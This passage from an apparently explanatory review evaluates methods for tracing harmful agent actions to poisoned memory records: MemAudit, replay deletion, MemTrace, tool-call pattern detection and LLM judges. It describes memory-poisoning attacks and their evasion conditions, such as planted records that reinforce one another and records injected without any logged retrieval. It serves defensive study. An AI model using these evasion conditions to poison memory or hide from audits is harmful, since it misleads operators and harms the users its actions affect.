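These tests were also easier than a real investigation because the harm score used the attack's exact goal. MemAudit can be run without knowing which records are malicious, but here an answer counted as harmful only if the question contained the trigger word and the answer was one of the attacker's letters. In the refund shop, someone would first have to decide that a refund was wrong, which may be debatable. The paper also reports success rates only for the attacked tasks, so it does not show how many good records the method deleted or whether the agent got worse at other work.

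The researchers also removed records differently in the two tests. The question-answering logs contained record identifiers, so the researchers could delete a record from the saved context. The shopping logs did not, so the software repeated the retrieval after each deletion. The replay score therefore measures what the agent relied on in the question-answering test and what a repair would achieve in the shopping test.

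Tan and colleagues tested only the MINJA attack. The inconsistency score would probably be less useful against someone who selectively keeps true records, since those records might not contradict each other.

### When planted records support each other

MemAudit stopped working when planted records made up about a quarter of the store. These are the attack success rates after auditing:

| Test | Contamination ratio | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
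|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions | 25% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions | 50% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Shopping | 15% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping | 24% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Shopping | 63% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 100.0% |

The paper does not report each ratio's success rate before auditing, so it is unclear whether the audit helped in the worst cases.

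Tan and colleagues explain the failure much as the example with three kettle records does. When enough planted records support the same action, removing one leaves others to take its place, so the replay score falls. The planted records also agree with one another, so they no longer look inconsistent. The researchers suggest restoring an earlier version of the store in such cases, which is possible only if the operator has kept one.

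A quarter should not be taken as a general limit, because whether replay works depends on how many planted records compete for the places in one prompt. With k = 1, three copies could prevent an auditor from finding the cause by deleting one record at a time from the store, even if they made up only 0.3% of a thousand records. An auditor might easily trace each of many planted records if every one concerned a different kind of request.

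### Did existing tools blame the model?

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, asked whether existing tools could tell that a harmful action came from memory. In their tests, a document that looked like company policy entered the shared memory of three agents and led them to include prohibited personal identifiers in reports. The paper's abstract says that the attribution system blamed the model in all 64 documented failures. The researchers had in fact tried three methods from Who&When, and only one of them did this:

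| Method | Answers in the 64 cases |
|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | "Memory" in 32, "model" in 32 |
| Narrow the log down by repeated halving | "Model" in 64 |
| Read the log step by step | "Memory, ambiguous" in 64 |

The first method could therefore answer "memory" and did so half the time. Ahad and colleagues count the ambiguous answers as wrong, arguing that an organisation would respond by retraining the model. But staff might well check the memory instead. Memory was also the true cause in every case, so a tool that always answered "memory" would have scored 100%. The test therefore cannot show whether a tool can distinguish memory failures from model failures.

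The replay method in the same paper did better. It first checks that the violation recurs in at least two of three runs. It then deletes records from the store one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and runs the agents three more times after each deletion. It identifies the cause as the first record whose removal stops the violation in at least two of those three runs.

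This found the planted document in 21 of 25 attack scenarios. The reported rate of 87.5% is 21 of 24, because it excludes one scenario in which the violation did not recur. In the other three, a model kept including patient identifiers after the document was deleted. The researchers attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the agents' earlier outputs, which the system also saved to memory. Deleting the document did not remove those outputs, just as deleting a faulty rule does not remove later records that contain the same error.

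The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. If those scenarios contained no violation, however, the method would normally have stopped at its first check, so this result is little evidence of how often it identifies the wrong record. Such errors could be common in a long search. Suppose the violation occurs in 80% of runs even when a record that didn't cause it is deleted. For each such deletion, there is about a 10% chance that most of three runs show no violation, which would wrongly identify the deleted record as the cause. After ten of these deletions, the chance of at least one wrong identification is about 67%. The planted documents matched the queries of several agents, so the search probably reached them early.

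The results come from the sixth version of the experiment, the first to meet all the researchers' criteria. Between versions, the researchers increased the number of repeated runs for some models and replaced one borderline document. The method found the cause in 76% to 84% of all attack scenarios across the six versions, a fairer summary than 87.5%. The method deletes one record at a time, so it would fail on the three kettle records.

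### Finding the operation that damaged a record

Sometimes an auditor knows which record was wrong but needs to find out how it became wrong. For example, an agent may have saved a supplier's account details correctly but lost the expiry date in a later update. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records every operation of a memory system as a graph, which links each message to the memories derived from it, their later versions, the searches that returned them and the final answer.

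Deng and colleagues look for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have made the answer correct if everything afterwards had worked properly. A language model follows the links in the graph and judges each operation. A second version lets the model search the operations by keyword. Neither version replays the later operations after a correction, because that would take too much computation and one of them could still fail, hiding the original cause.

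The researchers annotated 160 failures from four memory systems. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| Method | Named the faulty operation | Named the type of error | Time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 18.8% | 51.9% | 0.9 minutes |
| Follow the graph | 38.1% | 54.4% | 4.1 minutes |
| Search the operations | 46.3% | 53.8% | 1.0 minutes |

Even the best method identified the wrong operation more than half the time. Reading the whole log did worst, partly because it left out many early operations and so tended to attribute errors to retrieval or the final answer. Following the graph worked better for errors that arose while the system was writing or updating a memory.

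The method needs the correct answer to each question to find the relevant messages. On three of the four systems, giving the model the right source messages and a description of the system raised the graph version's accuracy from 44.2% to 58.3%. An auditor of a disputed refund may have neither a correct answer nor a list of the relevant messages. The tests also involved questions about past conversations, where a fact is either present or missing, whereas a refund precedent can influence a decision without containing any error.

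Imperfect tracing can still help developers. Deng and colleagues used the traced failures to revise the instructions inside Mem0, a commercial memory system, and its score on a set of questions rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they revised the instructions without tracing, the score fell to 44.7%.

### Patterns in the log of tool calls

A less demanding approach is to look for a telltale sequence of actions, such as consulting memory and then sending data to someone. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found that this works only if the agent retrieves memories through a tool call that appears in the log. When the agent could get the planted information only through such a call, the retrieval came first in all 289 successful attacks.

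If software puts records into the prompt automatically, the log of tool calls shows no retrieval. In a version of MINJA run on GPT-4.1, the pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks when the agent retrieved the record itself and in none of 141 when the software supplied it. These attacks came from only about ten distinct scenarios in each condition, so the counts overstate the strength of the evidence, but the reason for the difference is clear. Many example stores deliver records automatically, so their operators would not see the retrieval unless they logged it separately. Leong notes that existing standards for monitoring agents include a way to log it.

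Even when the pattern is visible, it does not separate attacks from ordinary work, because agents also consult memory before sending legitimate emails. In tests with 13 models, the pattern falsely flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If one session in a hundred were an attack, at least 96 of every 100 alerts would be false. Checking the recipient did not solve the problem, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but has since withdrawn that advice. An auditor can use the pattern to show that a retrieval preceded an action, but not that the retrieved record caused it.

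### Judging whether an agent used a record

A language model can also read the log of a run and judge whether the agent used each record it received. Xu and colleagues did this for 8,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, using GPT-6 Luna as the agent with three memory systems. The judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared each record with the information the agent already had, then examined the agent's later actions. It could mark a record as "acted on" only with evidence such as the agent using a specific detail that came from no other source, or changing direction right after receiving the record. Software checked that the judge had read the steps it cited.

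Most retrieved records had no visible effect. Depending on the memory system, 72% to 99% of the records in an average delivery were irrelevant, and the agent did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. The judge found 714 records that the agent had acted on. Of these, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and the effect of the other 213 was unclear.

A record's accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would do harm. The evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful records, and another 5 were irrelevant to the task. Ten records made false claims but still helped, sometimes because testing a wrong suggestion revealed the real fault. An auditor who searches a store for false records would therefore miss most of the harmful ones and remove some useful ones. A record's history was a better predictor. Two records accounted for 7 of the 10 harmful uses in one memory system, and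 both did harm every time the agent acted on them.

The study also shows how easily an auditor could blame memory for a failure that happened by chance. In 87 runs, an agent with memory failed at a task that the same agent had solved in all four runs without memory. The judge found that the agent had acted on no record in 80 of these runs and on a harmful record in 1. Overall success rates with and without memory differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

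However, Xu and colleagues did not rerun the agent without the records, so the verdicts are inferred from the log and don't establish what the agent would have done without those records. The strict standard for "acted on" also suits coding tasks, where a record may name a particular file or function. A refund precedent might only make the agent slightly more lenient. If the agent's reasoning didn't mention the precedent, a judge applying this standard would probably find no influence, even though repeated replays could reveal some.

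A less strict judge can attribute most failures to retrieved examples. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, gave GPT-4.1-mini examples of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Gemini 3.0 Flash then judged 53 tasks on which the smaller model failed and the larger one succeeded, and attributed 48 of the failures to the retrieved examples. The researchers call this kind of attribution imperfect. They also examined only failures, so they don't show how often the judge would have found similar faults in the examples retrieved in successful runs.

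In 33 of the 48 cases, the judge attributed the failure to examples that did not show something the agent needed, such as how to use a particular function or handle an error. Only about 4 cases involved contradictory examples. If the judge was right, most of these failures came from records that the retriever did not supply. Deleting records one at a time cannot identify this cause, so the auditor would have to add a suitable example and see whether the agent then succeeds.
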